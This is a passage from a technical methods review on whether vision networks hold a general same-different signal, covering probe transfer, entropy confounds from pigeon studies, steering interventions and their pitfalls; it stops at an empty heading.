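Networks often have several directions for what people would call one concept. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, looked for such directions in 46 image networks. For example, they studied the change from two to three in pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. For each kind of picture, they paired examples of "two" with the most similar examples of "three" and measured whether the differences pointed the same way. They then tested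 whether the average direction from one kind of picture fitted the differences in another kind better than it fitted differences between random pictures.

| Concept | Direction detectable within one kind of picture | Direction carries over to another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% of cases | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Ancient to modern | 100% | 81.7% |

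Sonthalia and colleagues call the pattern *fragmented linearity*. In MAE, the direction for dots carried over to spheres, with an average cosine of 0.30, but not detectably to fingers or digits. A researcher who tested only dots and spheres could easily have concluded that MAE has a general direction for number. In SigLIP, which learns from images with captions, the direction carried over between all four kinds of picture, though the cosines ranged from 0.17 to 0.54. These results show that success on one pair of dimensions is poor evidence about the others. They don't predict how often sameness will transfer, because none of the concepts tested is a relation between two items.

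Even if every dimension shares the same direction, the network may not use a single comparison for all of them. It could compare colours with one set of units and shapes with another, then add both results to that direction, and a probe would transfer perfectly. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make the general point about brain recordings that decoding reveals the products of a computation but not the process. A partial test is to use a dimension that the network had little need to compare during training, such as the number of notches in an outline. If the network registers the notches at all, a general comparison should extend to them, while separate comparisons probably won't.

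### Variety in the display

A probe may also transfer because some other property correlates with the label in both source and target. The usual test is to remove that property from the target. For example, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trains probes on frozen features of ordinary photographs to separate the main object from its background, then tests them on pictures with randomly replaced textures, where a probe that relied on texture would fail.

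The most thoroughly studied rival explanation to a concept of sameness is sensitivity to the variety of the display. Young and Wasserman, in *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination*, describe experiments from 1997 in which four pigeons pecked one button for 16 identical icons and another for 16 different ones. After 4,800 trials, the birds were right 93% of the time on the training icons and 79% on new icons. The score on new icons is well above chance and might have passed for evidence of the concept.

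The pigeons then saw mixed arrays, such as two icons repeated eight times each or eight icons repeated twice each. They chose "different" more often as the mixture became more varied. If they had learned "all the same" against "not all the same", they should have treated every mixture as "different". In the last experiment, every mixture contained four kinds of icon, in proportions from 13-1-1-1 to 4-4-4-4, and the birds' choices still depended on the proportions.

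Young and Wasserman measured variety by *entropy*:

*H = −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ*

Here *pₐ* is the share of the display that icon *a* takes up. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits and sixteen different icons have 4. The 13-1-1-1 mixture has about 1 bit and the 4-4-4-4 mixture has 2. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination* reports that entropy explained 85% of the variation between types of mixed display, compared with 70% for the number of different icons and 60% for the frequency of the most common one.

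Entropy also explains why the pigeons failed when the arrays shrank to two icons. Two different icons have an entropy of 1 bit, which is closer to the 0 of a "same" array than to the 4 of a "different" one. Young, Wasserman and Garner found in *Effects of Number of Items on the Pigeon's Discrimination* that showing fewer icons hurt accuracy only on "different" displays. Entropy predicts this result because identical icons have zero entropy however many there are.

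In the Conclusions section of their review, Young and Wasserman report that most people behaved differently from the pigeons. About 80% chose "different" for nearly every mixture, while the other 20% gave graded responses like the pigeons'. They also tested a lower-level explanation, that the birds had noticed the visual regularity of repeated icons. They shifted each icon by a few random pixels until "same" and "different" arrays had nearly identical spatial-frequency profiles, and the birds did just as well.

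Variety is a serious rival explanation for a probe's high transfer score because it also predicts transfer between dimensions. In design B, two objects that match only in colour have 0 bits of variety in colour and 1 bit in shape, while two that match on neither have 1 bit in each. A detector that adds up variety across the dimensions therefore separates the labels perfectly, whichever dimension the researcher tests. A detector that measured the variety of whole objects would fail, because every picture would have 1 bit.

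The researcher can apply the trained probe to the mixed arrays, which are pictures of four objects that can be all alike (AAAA), all different (ABCD) or something in between. Entropy measures the variety in each picture, and AAAA, AAAB, AABB, AABC and ABCD have entropies of 0, 0.81, 1, 1.5 and 2 bits. If the probe's score falls steadily as entropy rises, the probe is tracking variety. If the score falls sharply from AAAA to AAAB and then stays level, the signal is closer to "all the same". Using four objects may shift every score, so she should compare the scores with each other and ignore the original threshold.

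Another test keeps the variety constant and changes only the grouping. One picture has two red discs together on the left and two blue discs together on the right. The other has a red and a blue disc on each side. Both contain the same four discs, so a detector that measures variety across the whole picture responds the same way to both. A researcher can train a probe on this contrast with colours and test it with shapes.

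Wasserman and Young argue in *Mechanisms of same–different conceptualization* that entropy is at the root of the same-different concept rather than a shortcut, since baboons and human adults use it too. With only two items, whether to call entropy a shortcut is partly a question of wording, because zero variety and sameness are the same thing. The distinction matters when a researcher claims that the network compares two particular objects, and the grouping test bears directly on that claim.

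### A count of matching features

A probe can also transfer by reading the counter described earlier, which adds up matching features. The researcher can look for such a count by combining the average scores of the four kinds of picture:

*I = s(both match) − s(only colour) − s(only shape) + s(neither)*

If one match raises the score by 1, *I* is 0 for a pure count, because the second match adds as much as the first, and −1 for a signal that registers whether anything matches, because the second match adds nothing. *I* is positive for a detector that responds only to objects identical in both respects. A colour-only detector also gives 0, but it doesn't transfer.

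If the value is near 0, the transfer can still be real, but she should describe the signal as an amount of agreement between the objects. To claim anything stronger, she still needs design C with a cue.

### The model's prepared answer

A network trained or prompted to answer "same" or "different" gives the same output for all the matching pairs it judges correctly, whichever dimension they match on. A probe near the output can therefore transfer by detecting the answer the network is about to give. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* reports that CLIP vision transformers fine-tuned on the task classified unfamiliar kinds of stimuli with nearly 100% accuracy under certain conditions. The final step of such a classifier is usually itself a linear readout. A probe that transfers at the last layer may only have rediscovered that readout, in which case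 it adds nothing to what the network's behaviour already shows.

With a model that follows instructions, the researcher can swap the response words. In half of the prompts she asks for "A" if the objects match and "B" if they don't, and in the other half she reverses the letters. Suppose the relation shifts the activations by a vector of length *r* and the prepared letter shifts them by a vector of length *a* at right angles to it. Under the first instruction, the difference between "same" and "different" is the sum of the two vectors. Under the reversed instruction the letter's part changes sign, so the alignment between the two differences is

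*α = (r² − a²) / (r² + a²)*

If the probe reads only the relation, α is 1 and the swap has no effect. If it reads only the letter, α is −1 and a probe that was right 95% of the time is now right 5% of the time. If the two signals are equally strong, α is 0 and accuracy falls to 50%, even though the activations contain a usable signal for the relation. Chance accuracy after the swap therefore doesn't show that this signal is missing.

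It's better to train the probe on equal numbers of examples with each instruction. The letter then carries no information about whether the objects match, so the probe has to rely on something else. The researcher can also fit a second probe to the model's letter and plot the accuracy of both at each layer. If the relation probe transfers from colour to shape at layers where the letter probe is still at chance, the letter the model is preparing to output can't explain the transfer. A fine-tuned image classifier has no response words to swap, so the researcher has to rely on comparing earlier and later layers. The problem doesn't arise in a frozen network that nobody has trained or asked to compare objects, because it has no answer to prepare.

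*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives some reason to expect that the signal a probe reads can be separate from the signal that drives the model's output. It traced the internal components behind each in four settings. Switching off the components specific to the output changed every answer but had almost no effect on the probe's score. Switching off those specific to the probe changed no answers in three settings and 25% in the fourth. The separation was incomplete, because switching off the components common to both changed between 17% and 78% of answers.

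### Which training conditions remove the dependence on detail

A probe could pass all these tests on one set of pictures and fail when the pictures get larger or the objects more complicated. Tong and Pehlevan developed a theory of when a network's solution depends on such details. They trained small networks to compare two vectors, then tested them on vectors not used in training. A setting called *richness* controls how much the hidden weights change during training. They change substantially in *rich* training and stay close to their random starting values in *lazy* training.

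With rich training, the hidden units come to resemble the four-unit solution described earlier: some add the two items and the others subtract one from the other. If the network trains on *L* different items, with *L* at least 3, its accuracy on new ones is approximately

*½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / 13(π − 2)))*

This gives 91% for three items and 97.5% for five. Tong and Pehlevan derive the 75% for two items separately. The formula doesn't include the length of the vectors, so longer vectors shouldn't require more training items. In lazy training, length matters a great deal, because the bound on the error shrinks only as *exp(−L/d²)*, where *d* is the length. Simulations agreed with both predictions. When Tong and Pehlevan added noise to the items, the rich networks came close to the best possible accuracy, while lazier ones tended to level off below it.

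They then trained the same kind of network on pictures:

| Task | What counts as "same" | Result on new items |
|---|---|---|
| PSVRT | Two blocks with the same random black-and-white pattern | Rich networks needed far fewer patterns and stayed perfect in larger images, while lazier ones got worse |
| Pentomino | The same five-square shape, possibly rotated | Rich networks needed fewer shapes, but declined somewhat in larger images |
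| CIFAR-100 | Two different photographs from the same category | Richer networks generally did better, but the richest did worst |

For CIFAR-100, the networks received activations from VGG-19, a frozen image classifier, and had to judge categories they had not seen in their own training. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that the richest network overfitted the limited number of photographs. A richer network is therefore not always better, at least on complicated images.

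These networks learned the task, so the results don't show what a frozen network already contains. The theory also covers new items, not new dimensions. A network that adds and subtracts whole vectors effectively detects whether two images are identical. It would tend to answer "different" for a red triangle and a red square, because their vectors don't cancel. It could be free of perceptual detail in Tong and Pehlevan's sense and still fail to transfer from colour to shape in design B. Their third criterion does apply to probes. The researcher can repeat the transfer test with larger images or more empty background, and a general signal should still transfer.

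### Held-out combinations and untrained networks

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) question how much any successful probe reveals about a network. With enough random nonlinear features, a linear probe can read out almost any smooth property of the input. In their simulation, networks with 1,024 units encoded a point in a square, and a linear probe recovered the point's position perfectly from both trained and untrained networks. Even outside the region where it was trained, the probe predicted 89% of the variation in position from the untrained networks, so transfer alone would hardly have distinguished them from the trained ones.

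They therefore propose three tests. *Reverse predictivity* predicts the activations from the known properties and measures how much of the variation in the activations those properties explain. *Spectral concentration* measures whether the properties account for the directions in which the activations vary most. The third test trains a probe under one condition and applies it under another, as a transfer test does. High scores don't prove that the properties dominate the activations, though low scores rule it out.

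The third test used the same scenes of people and animals drawn in two visual styles, with probes trained to predict positions. In DINOv3, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, and in an untrained copy it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. DINOv3 therefore kept its advantage over its untrained copy when the style changed. This was not true of every network. With a different probing procedure, CLIP scored 0.34 across styles and its untrained copy 0.31, while an untrained ResNet-50 scored 0.46 and the trained one 0.27.

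They had only one style for three standard collections of pictures, so there they held out combinations instead. They took two properties, trained the probe on half of their combinations and tested it on the other half, so that every individual value had appeared in training. For DINOv3, the shares of variation that the probe predicted were:

| Pictures | Pretrained, ordinary test | Pretrained, new combinations | Untrained, ordinary test | Untrained, new combinations |
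|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Holding out combinations made almost no difference, and on 3D Shapes the untrained network did as well as the trained one. These probes predicted properties of single objects, and a relation may be harder to predict. Still, a same-different test that holds out only combinations of familiar colours and shapes could have the same weakness. Success on it shows little unless the researcher also reports results from an ordinary test and from an untrained copy of the network.

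Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretrained networks lie between a random feature map and one organised around the properties in question. A same-different signal could account for an especially small share of a layer's variation. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, each with a noise standard deviation of 1, and a match shifts them by a vector of length 4. A probe along that vector is right 98% of the time, but sameness accounts for only 0.4% of the variation in the layer. High accuracy doesn't show that sameness is one of the main things the layer encodes.

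### What the researcher may write

After one successful transfer, with new values in the target and a comparison with untrained copies, she could write:

In layer 8 of this network, a linear direction fitted to colour matches also separates matching from mismatched shapes. The test shapes were absent from training, and the separation is better than in untrained copies of the network.

If a researcher recentred the scores, she should say so. She can call the readout invariant if the score also does not predict the dimension within each label. If she hasn't tested variety, a count of matches or a prepared answer as explanations for the transfer, she should say which of them remain possible.

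Success across many dimensions supports a broader claim, particularly if she trains on all but one of them, tests on the one she left out, and repeats this for each in turn. With six dimensions she could write:

A direction fitted to any five of the six features (colour, shape, texture, size, orientation and number of parts) separates matching from mismatched pairs on the sixth.

High transfer scores on all six dimensions are good evidence that these dimensions share a signal. They don't show that the network uses the signal, which requires an intervention. The probe could also still fail on many other dimensions. If the six were a random sample of all the possible dimensions, six successes out of six would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with failure on up to 39% of the rest.

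## Checking whether the model uses the direction the probe found

A probe can read a signal perfectly even if the network never uses it. Suppose the later layers base their answer on a weighted sum of the activations, *r·h*, and a match shifts the activations by a vector *u*. The match then changes the answer's score by *r·u*, which is zero if *r* and *u* are at right angles, however well a probe separates the pairs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) mentions a language model whose activations let a linear decoder read the moral framing of a prompt. The direction encoding the framing was nearly at right angles to the direction behind the model's judgements, and the framing had no measurable effect on its verdicts.

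A readable signal can also be left over from an earlier step. Once the network has copied the result of a comparison to other tokens, the result may still be readable at the original token, but changing it there no longer affects the answer.

To test whether the model uses the direction, the researcher changes the activations and checks whether the model's answer changes as predicted. This test, called an *intervention*, requires a model that gives an answer, so it is limited to networks fine-tuned on a same-different task and models that can answer questions.

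### Adding the direction to a pair

The simplest intervention adds the probe's direction to the activations:

1. Choose held-out pairs that the network judges correctly.
2. Run a "same" picture up to the chosen layer and add a vector that points from "same" towards "different" to the pair's tokens.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record the answer.
4. Do the reverse with "different" pairs.
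5. As a control, add the "same" direction to pairs that already match. The answer should stay as it was.

Step 4 guards against a network that answers "different" after any disturbance. In such a network, adding the "different" direction to "same" pairs will look like a success. The control in step 5 also helps, but it is easy to pass because it pushes the activations further from the boundary. Adding vectors of the same length in unrelated directions is a harder control.

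The length of the added vector matters as much as its direction, and a natural unit for it is the distance between the average "same" and average "different" activations. Suppose the averages lie two standard deviations either side of the threshold, and the later layers use the same direction and threshold as the probe. If the researcher adds a fraction *t* of the full distance, the share of "same" pairs that cross the threshold is *Φ(2(2t − 1))*. This gives 16% at a quarter of the distance, 50% at half and 98% at the full distance. If the answers start to flip only at five times the full distance, the intervention probably isn't flipping them by imitating a mismatch.

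### Taking the direction from another dimension

To test transfer, the researcher takes the direction the probe found for the source feature, say colour, and adds it to the model's activations on pairs that differ or match in shape, the target feature. She chooses the layer and strength using only colour pairs. If the model's answers about shape flip, a direction found without shape labels affects how the model judges shape.

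The added vector may still contain more than the shared signal. In the imaginary network behind the transfer matrix, a colour match raises a general signal by 1 and a colour-only signal by 3, while a shape match raises only the general signal, by 1. She subtracts the whole colour difference to turn a matching shape pair into a mismatch. This lowers the general signal from 1 to 0, as it should, but it also lowers the colour-only signal from 0 to −3, far below anything the network produces for real pictures. If the answer depends on both signals, it may flip because of the change in the colour-only signal.

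Shortening the vector doesn't solve this. The full vector moves the colour probe's score ten times as far as a real shape mismatch does, so a tenth of it would move the score by the right amount but lower the general signal by only 0.1. She can instead split the colour direction into the part that lies along the target's own "same"-"different" direction and the remainder, and add each separately. If the remainder alone flips the answers, the experiment doesn't show that the network uses a shared signal. Starting from shape avoids the problem in this network, because the shape direction contains only the general signal.

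### Same and different inside fine-tuned vision transformers

Lepori and colleagues ran the probing and intervention experiments on vision transformers they had fine-tuned for relational match-to-sample. Each picture contained a "display" pair in the top left corner and a "sample" pair elsewhere, drawn from 16 shapes in 16 colours, and the network had to judge whether the two pairs showed the same relation. Objects counted as matching only if they shared both colour and shape. The CLIP network was right on 98.3% of new pictures and the DINOv2 network on 98.2%.

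This task suits an intervention well because the answer depends on whether the relations within the two pairs match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a circuit with the same structure as a worked example. The circuit compares two inputs, compares two others, and then compares the results. On the paper's account, a network implements such a circuit if changing its internal states has the same effect as changing the corresponding steps of the circuit. Changing the network's representation of one pair from "same" to "different" should therefore turn the answer to "different" if the other pair is "same", and to "same" if the other pair is "different". A vector that only pushed the network towards one answer would fail in one of these cases.

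For each layer, Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe on the tokens of a pair to predict whether the pair matched. They used the probe's weights for "same" and its weights for "different" as two directions. They then added the "different" direction to the tokens of a matching pair, or the "same" direction to those of a mismatched pair, and checked whether the model's final answer flipped. As a control, they added the "same" direction to matching pairs and the "different" direction to mismatched pairs.

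In the CLIP network, probe accuracy reached its ceiling around layer 5 and stayed there. The intervention reliably flipped the answer at layer 5, but its success rate dropped sharply after that. The control had little effect at any layer. The intervention also worked very well in the DINOv2 network. It worked much less well in networks pretrained with DINO, MAE or ImageNet labels, although these networks classified 88% to 93% of new pictures correctly. Halving or doubling the added vectors in the DINO and ImageNet networks made little difference.

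The gap between the two curves after layer 5 shows why probe accuracy can't replace an intervention. With only the probe, a researcher might have chosen layer 9 as readily as layer 5. The most likely explanation for the gap is that later layers perform a later step of the computation. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaks at layer 5, and attention between the pairs peaks after that, so later layers may already have compared the two relations and stored the result elsewhere.

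The size of the added vectors could also explain some of the drop. Lepori and colleagues added the probe's weights without rescaling them. If activations double in size from one layer to another, weights half as large give the same probe scores, so the added vector is a quarter as large relative to the activations. One could separate the two explanations by repeating the experiment at each layer with vectors scaled to the natural distance between "same" and "different" pairs.

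The result at layer 5 is good evidence that the network represents each pair's relation independently of the pair's particular colours and shapes, and that later layers use this representation. One vector works for many different pairs and changes the answer in the direction the task requires.

The experiment doesn't test transfer from one dimension to another, because the probe's training and test pictures both varied in colour and shape. Matching pairs were identical in both. If Lepori and colleagues drew the mismatched pairs evenly from all the possible ones, 88% of them differed in both. A signal for "these two objects are identical" would therefore produce the same results as a signal for sameness on any dimension. The test pictures also used the same 16 colours and 16 shapes as the training pictures. Because the networks were fine-tuned on the task, the experiment can't show whether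 the signal existed before fine-tuning.

A researcher could use the same networks for a transfer test by training the probe on pairs with matching shapes whose colours match or differ, then intervening on pairs with matching colours whose shapes match or differ. The networks already have to give the right answer for both kinds of pair. But this is design A, which an identity signal can pass.

### Replacing colours and shapes with new vectors

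Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the comparison works on colours and shapes that don't exist. They used networks trained on the simpler task of judging whether two objects match. They first had to find which part of an object's activations encodes its colour and which part encodes its shape.

They did this with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations and then selects some of the rotated coordinates. The aim is to find coordinates that change only the colour, or only the shape, when copied from one picture to another. For example, the first picture might show a red triangle and a blue triangle, so the correct answer is "different". Copying blue from an object in a second picture into the red triangle should change the answer to "same". The correct answer for the second picture is also "different", so copying the answer itself can't produce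 "same".

The search found separate codes for colour and shape in the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2. In CLIP, success was at chance or below from layer 5 onwards. When Lepori and colleagues copied from the wrong object in the second picture, the answers flipped no more often than chance, which suggests that the codes belong to individual objects.

They then replaced the colour code, or the shape code, of both objects with new vectors. To make a "same" pair they used one vector twice, and to make a "different" pair they used two different vectors. They tried four kinds:

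| New vector | How they made it | Result in the CLIP network |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add the codes of two known objects | Worked best |
| Interpolation | Average the codes of two known objects | Worked less well |
| Sampled | Draw each coordinate from a normal distribution fitted to known codes | Rarely worked |
| Random | Draw each coordinate from a standard normal distribution | Did not work |

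All the methods did best at layers 2 and 3, just before the objects' tokens begin to attend strongly to each other.

Distance may explain why sums and interpolations give different results, even though the sum of two codes is just twice their average. If the codes are independent draws, two sums are typically 1.4 times as far apart as two ordinary codes, while two averages are only 0.7 times as far apart. Averages may be harder to tell apart, then, when the answer should be "different".

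Sampled vectors lose any correlations between coordinates because each coordinate is drawn separately. In the main CLIP network, they also lose the differences between the parts of an object. Each object covers four tokens, and Lepori and colleagues put the same sampled vector into all four, whereas they built the sums and averages token by token. This second loss can't be the whole explanation, because a version of CLIP with one token per object gave broadly similar results.

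Lepori and colleagues call the relation only "somewhat abstract" because of this pattern. A fully abstract comparison would check only whether two vectors were equal, so it would work on any pair. The network's comparison extends beyond the colours and shapes it has seen, so it can't rely on a memorised list of objects. But it needs vectors that resemble the familiar codes. The evidence for this need is weaker than it looks, because random vectors could have failed by disrupting the later layers in ways unrelated to the comparison. The test also covers new values only within colour or within shape, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the same comparison for both.

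### Edits that are too strong

A large enough vector in almost any direction can change a network's output. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports its largest steering effects at a strength outside the normal range of the activations and does not compare its directions with random ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the moral concepts.

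Testing several strengths of the added vector, and comparing each with the natural distance between the classes, only partly shows whether the model uses the probe's direction. Random directions are a weak control. In a layer with 1,000 activations, a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.03 with any given direction, so adding it barely changes the activations along the directions that later layers use. A better control takes the difference between the activations of two "same" pictures and scales it to the length of the added vector. The activations do vary in this direction, but it doesn't separate the labels. If adding this vector flips the answers as often as adding the probe's vector, the probe's direction has no special role.

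### Activations the network never produces

Even a vector of natural length can create activations that no picture would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods produced such activations, including DAS and adding the average difference between two classes.

They give an example with three hidden units whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Each class has two natural patterns of activation. The intervention adds the average of A minus the average of B to each B pattern:

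| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first pattern | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second pattern | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first pattern, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second pattern, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention flips both answers to A, but for the first B pattern the flip comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. The experiment's apparent success would therefore mislead a researcher about how the network normally recognises A.

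Unnatural activations aren't always a problem, because the unusual component can't affect the answer if the later layers don't use it. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim a researcher is making. They also show that an intervention can be harmless in one context and make the network give a third answer in another. A researcher should therefore repeat a same-different intervention with other layouts and backgrounds, and check whether it activates units that are inactive for unedited pictures.

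They also suggest moving the altered activations to the nearest point in the region spanned by the natural examples of the intended class. In their example, this stops the answer from flipping, which they take to confirm that the unnatural activations caused the effect. But the nearest point is the average of the two A patterns, and the network assigns that average to B. No input produces the average either, so this correction can make a valid intervention look like a failure.

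Another option is to use activations from real pictures. Geiger and colleagues describe *interchange interventions*, which set part of a network to the value it would have for another input. The researcher could copy all of a pair's tokens from a "different" picture into a "same" picture with the same layout. Each copied token is then realistic, although the combination of these tokens with the rest of the picture may not be. If the researcher copies only some coordinates, even the individual tokens may be unrealistic, because the copied and original coordinates may never occur together.

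### Searches that create their own effect

A further objection to DAS is that it looks for coordinates that change the answer and, with enough freedom, might find a way to control the network that the network itself doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this in a toy network with three hidden units. The first and third copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so in normal use only the third unit affects the output.

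Suppose the input rises by 1, and a researcher copies only the change along the diagonal between the first two units. That change comes entirely from the first unit, but copying it raises both units by ½. Since the output counts the second unit twice, it rises by 1, exactly as it would if she had copied the third unit. The effect comes from combining a unit that the output ignores with one that is otherwise constant, so the diagonal only appears to carry the input to the output. She can test for this by removing the part of the direction that the output ignores and repeating the intervention. This leaves only the second unit, which has no change to copy, so the effect disappears.

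Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how often DAS produces effects beyond those of the network itself. They compared its effects with those of copying the entire state at the same place, which involves no search. In six language models, the direction DAS found changed the output significantly more than the entire state did at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the direction had an effect even though copying the entire state had no significant positive effect, but most of these effects were small. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the search to match the effect of the entire state instead of rewarding larger effects.

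Researchers disagree about what such effects mean. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a reply to the toy-network argument that treats them as possible evidence of hidden causal structure. Even if that is right, the effects don't show that the network uses the direction on ordinary pictures, which is the question in a same-different test.

This objection applies less to the probe's direction, because training a probe doesn't use the network's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested the difference between class averages, which involves no search for an effect. Its total effect was 0.88 times that of copying the entire state, excluding one task where the class didn't determine the answer. But they copied the change along a direction from one input to another instead of adding a fixed vector, so their figures don't carry over directly to the match-to-sample experiment.

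The new-vector experiment does depend on DAS. The failed attempts to copy from the wrong object suggest that the search can't flip answers with just any content, but they don't measure how much of the effect the network would produce without the search. To measure this, a researcher could choose a second picture whose object differs from the original only in colour, and copy all of that object's tokens. If this flips fewer answers than copying the colour code alone, part of the colour code's effect comes from the search.

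## What a low transfer score shows

A transfer score near 50% may mean that the network has no general signal for sameness, but it can also result from a misplaced threshold, a badly chosen layer, or shapes that the network can hardly tell apart. The score can also be this low when the network has a general signal but the probe learned a stronger one that works only for colour.

### Four patterns of failure

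The researcher should check that the probe works on new values of its own dimension before looking at the target. A colour probe that fails on new colours has learned nothing that could transfer to shape. If the probe passes, the target ceiling and the AUC narrow down the cause of the low transfer score. She should look at the ceiling first, because the AUC means little if no linear probe can separate the shape pairs.

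| Target ceiling | AUC of the source probe | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | The relation is absent or not linearly readable at this point | Try to decode the shapes themselves |
| High | High | Threshold shift | Recentre the scores |
| High | Near 0.5 | The probe's direction carries no signal for the target | Train on several dimensions |
| High | Well below 0.5 | The direction is reversed in the target | Check the labels, then try other values |

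Many scores will fall between these rows. An AUC of 0.7 usually means that the source direction captures part of the target signal, and the threshold may also have shifted.

On a balanced set, a linear probe can reach 75% accuracy even if the network has never compared the two items. A ceiling of 75% or less is therefore low for this purpose, even though 75% is well above chance. If the ceiling is this low, the researcher can train a probe to classify each object's shape from that object's tokens, and test it on new pictures of the same shapes. If the probe can't distinguish squares from triangles, she needs clearer shapes or another layer. If it can, the network encodes the shapes but either hasn't compared them or holds the result in a form that a linear probe can't read there.

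The relation may also be readable somewhere else in the network. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, for example, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) pasted two objects onto a plain background in four arrangements, changing only the relation between them, and showed the pictures to ten image encoders trained with captions. These encoders end by *pooling* their patch tokens into a single vector. Probes on that vector could tell almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but for nine of the ten encoders they were near chance at telling which object was on the left. A fixed formula applied to the patch tokens picked the right arrangement out of four in 81% to 99% of cases. The formula works out the arrangement from the objects' positions, so its success shows that the patch tokens keep the positions, but it doesn't show that the encoder has compared them.

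If the ceiling and the AUC are both high, the source direction separates the classes in the target and only the threshold is wrong. Recentring should then raise the accuracy to roughly what the AUC implies. For example, if the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.93 corresponds to about 85% accuracy with a threshold midway between the class means.

If a probe predicts how much two objects differ, instead of just whether they differ, a researcher has to correct the scale of its predictions as well as recentre. Kutluozen and colleagues transferred probes for position between two drawing styles in frozen DINOv3. The predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other. But the scale of the activations differed between styles, and even after centring the usual measure of fit was −58.8, where 1 is perfect and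 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Rescaling the predictions on half of the target pictures raised it to 0.16 and 0.31, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for untrained copies. A same-different probe doesn't need this correction, because stretching its scores around the threshold doesn't change the labels.

A high ceiling with an AUC near 0.5 means that the target contains the signal but the source direction doesn't capture it. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found something similar in photographs of two objects, though their directions came from captions rather than a source-trained probe. Linear probes on the pooled vector distinguished left from right with 65% to 94% accuracy, but ranking the photographs by their similarity to a caption naming the relation was right only 50.2% of the time on average. The caption and image directions were nearly at right angles in every encoder, with cosines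 between -0.08 and 0.08.

An AUC well below 0.5 is also informative, since an AUC of 0.2 separates the classes as well as one of 0.8 does, with their order reversed. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports such an inverted axis. The inversion also appeared between the chased prey and the other prey, where accuracy was 26%.

The labels can cause such a reversal. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on a language model to separate honest from dishonest statements. In one set of statements, a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected and was labeled as the lie. A probe trained on this set had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A signal for factual truth would produce this result, because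 true statements have opposite labels in the two sets. In a same-different test, a similar reversal could come from a coding mistake or from a shortcut that changes sign, such as matching objects being closer together in the source and further apart in the target. With only a few shapes, a reversal can also arise by chance, so one with a systematic cause should recur when the values are divided differently.

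### How a probe can miss a shared direction

Even a chance-level AUC with a high ceiling doesn't show that colour and shape share no direction. Suppose a network has three directions at right angles to one another. The shared direction responds to matches of either kind, the colour direction only to colour matches, and the shape direction only to shape matches. On colour pictures, the average "same" pair lies 1 unit above the midpoint on the shared direction and 3 units above it on the colour direction. The average "different" pair lies equally far below the midpoint on each. Shape pictures follow the same pattern, with the shape direction in place of the colour direction. The noise in every direction has a standard deviation of 1.

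Written in the order (shared, colour, shape), the averages for "same" pairs are (1, 3, 0) in the source and (1, 0, 3) in the target. The best colour probe points along (1, 3, 0), which has length √10. The distance from the threshold to the average "same" score is then:

*source: (1·1 + 3·3 + 0·0) / √10 = √10 ≈ 3.16*

*target: (1·1 + 3·0 + 0·3) / √10 = 1/√10 ≈ 0.32*

The probe is right on *Φ*(3.16) = 99.9% of colour pairs and *Φ*(0.32) = 62% of shape pairs. The alignment between source and target is 0.1, and the formula from Yang and colleagues gives the same 62%. A probe that used only the shared direction would have a distance of 1 in both sets and be right on *Φ*(1) = 84% of pairs in each.

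The probe relies mostly on a direction that is only noise in the target feature, as in the imaginary network behind the transfer matrix. More training pictures wouldn't help, because the probe is already the best possible one for colour.

Transfer gets worse still if shape matches push the colour direction the other way:

| Effect of a shape match on the colour direction | Colour probe on shape | AUC | Shared direction alone |
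|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0.67 | 84% |
| Down by ⅓ | 50% | 0.50 | 84% |
| Down by 1 | 26% | 0.19 | 84% |

The shared direction is equally good in all three rows, so neither chance-level nor reversed transfer rules it out.

Mixtures of shared and domain-specific directions occur in practice. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) reports that directions learned from photographs of textures did better on textures than directions learned from aircraft, while the aircraft directions did better on aircraft. It also reports that both sets of directions contained features common to the two domains.

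### Training on several dimensions

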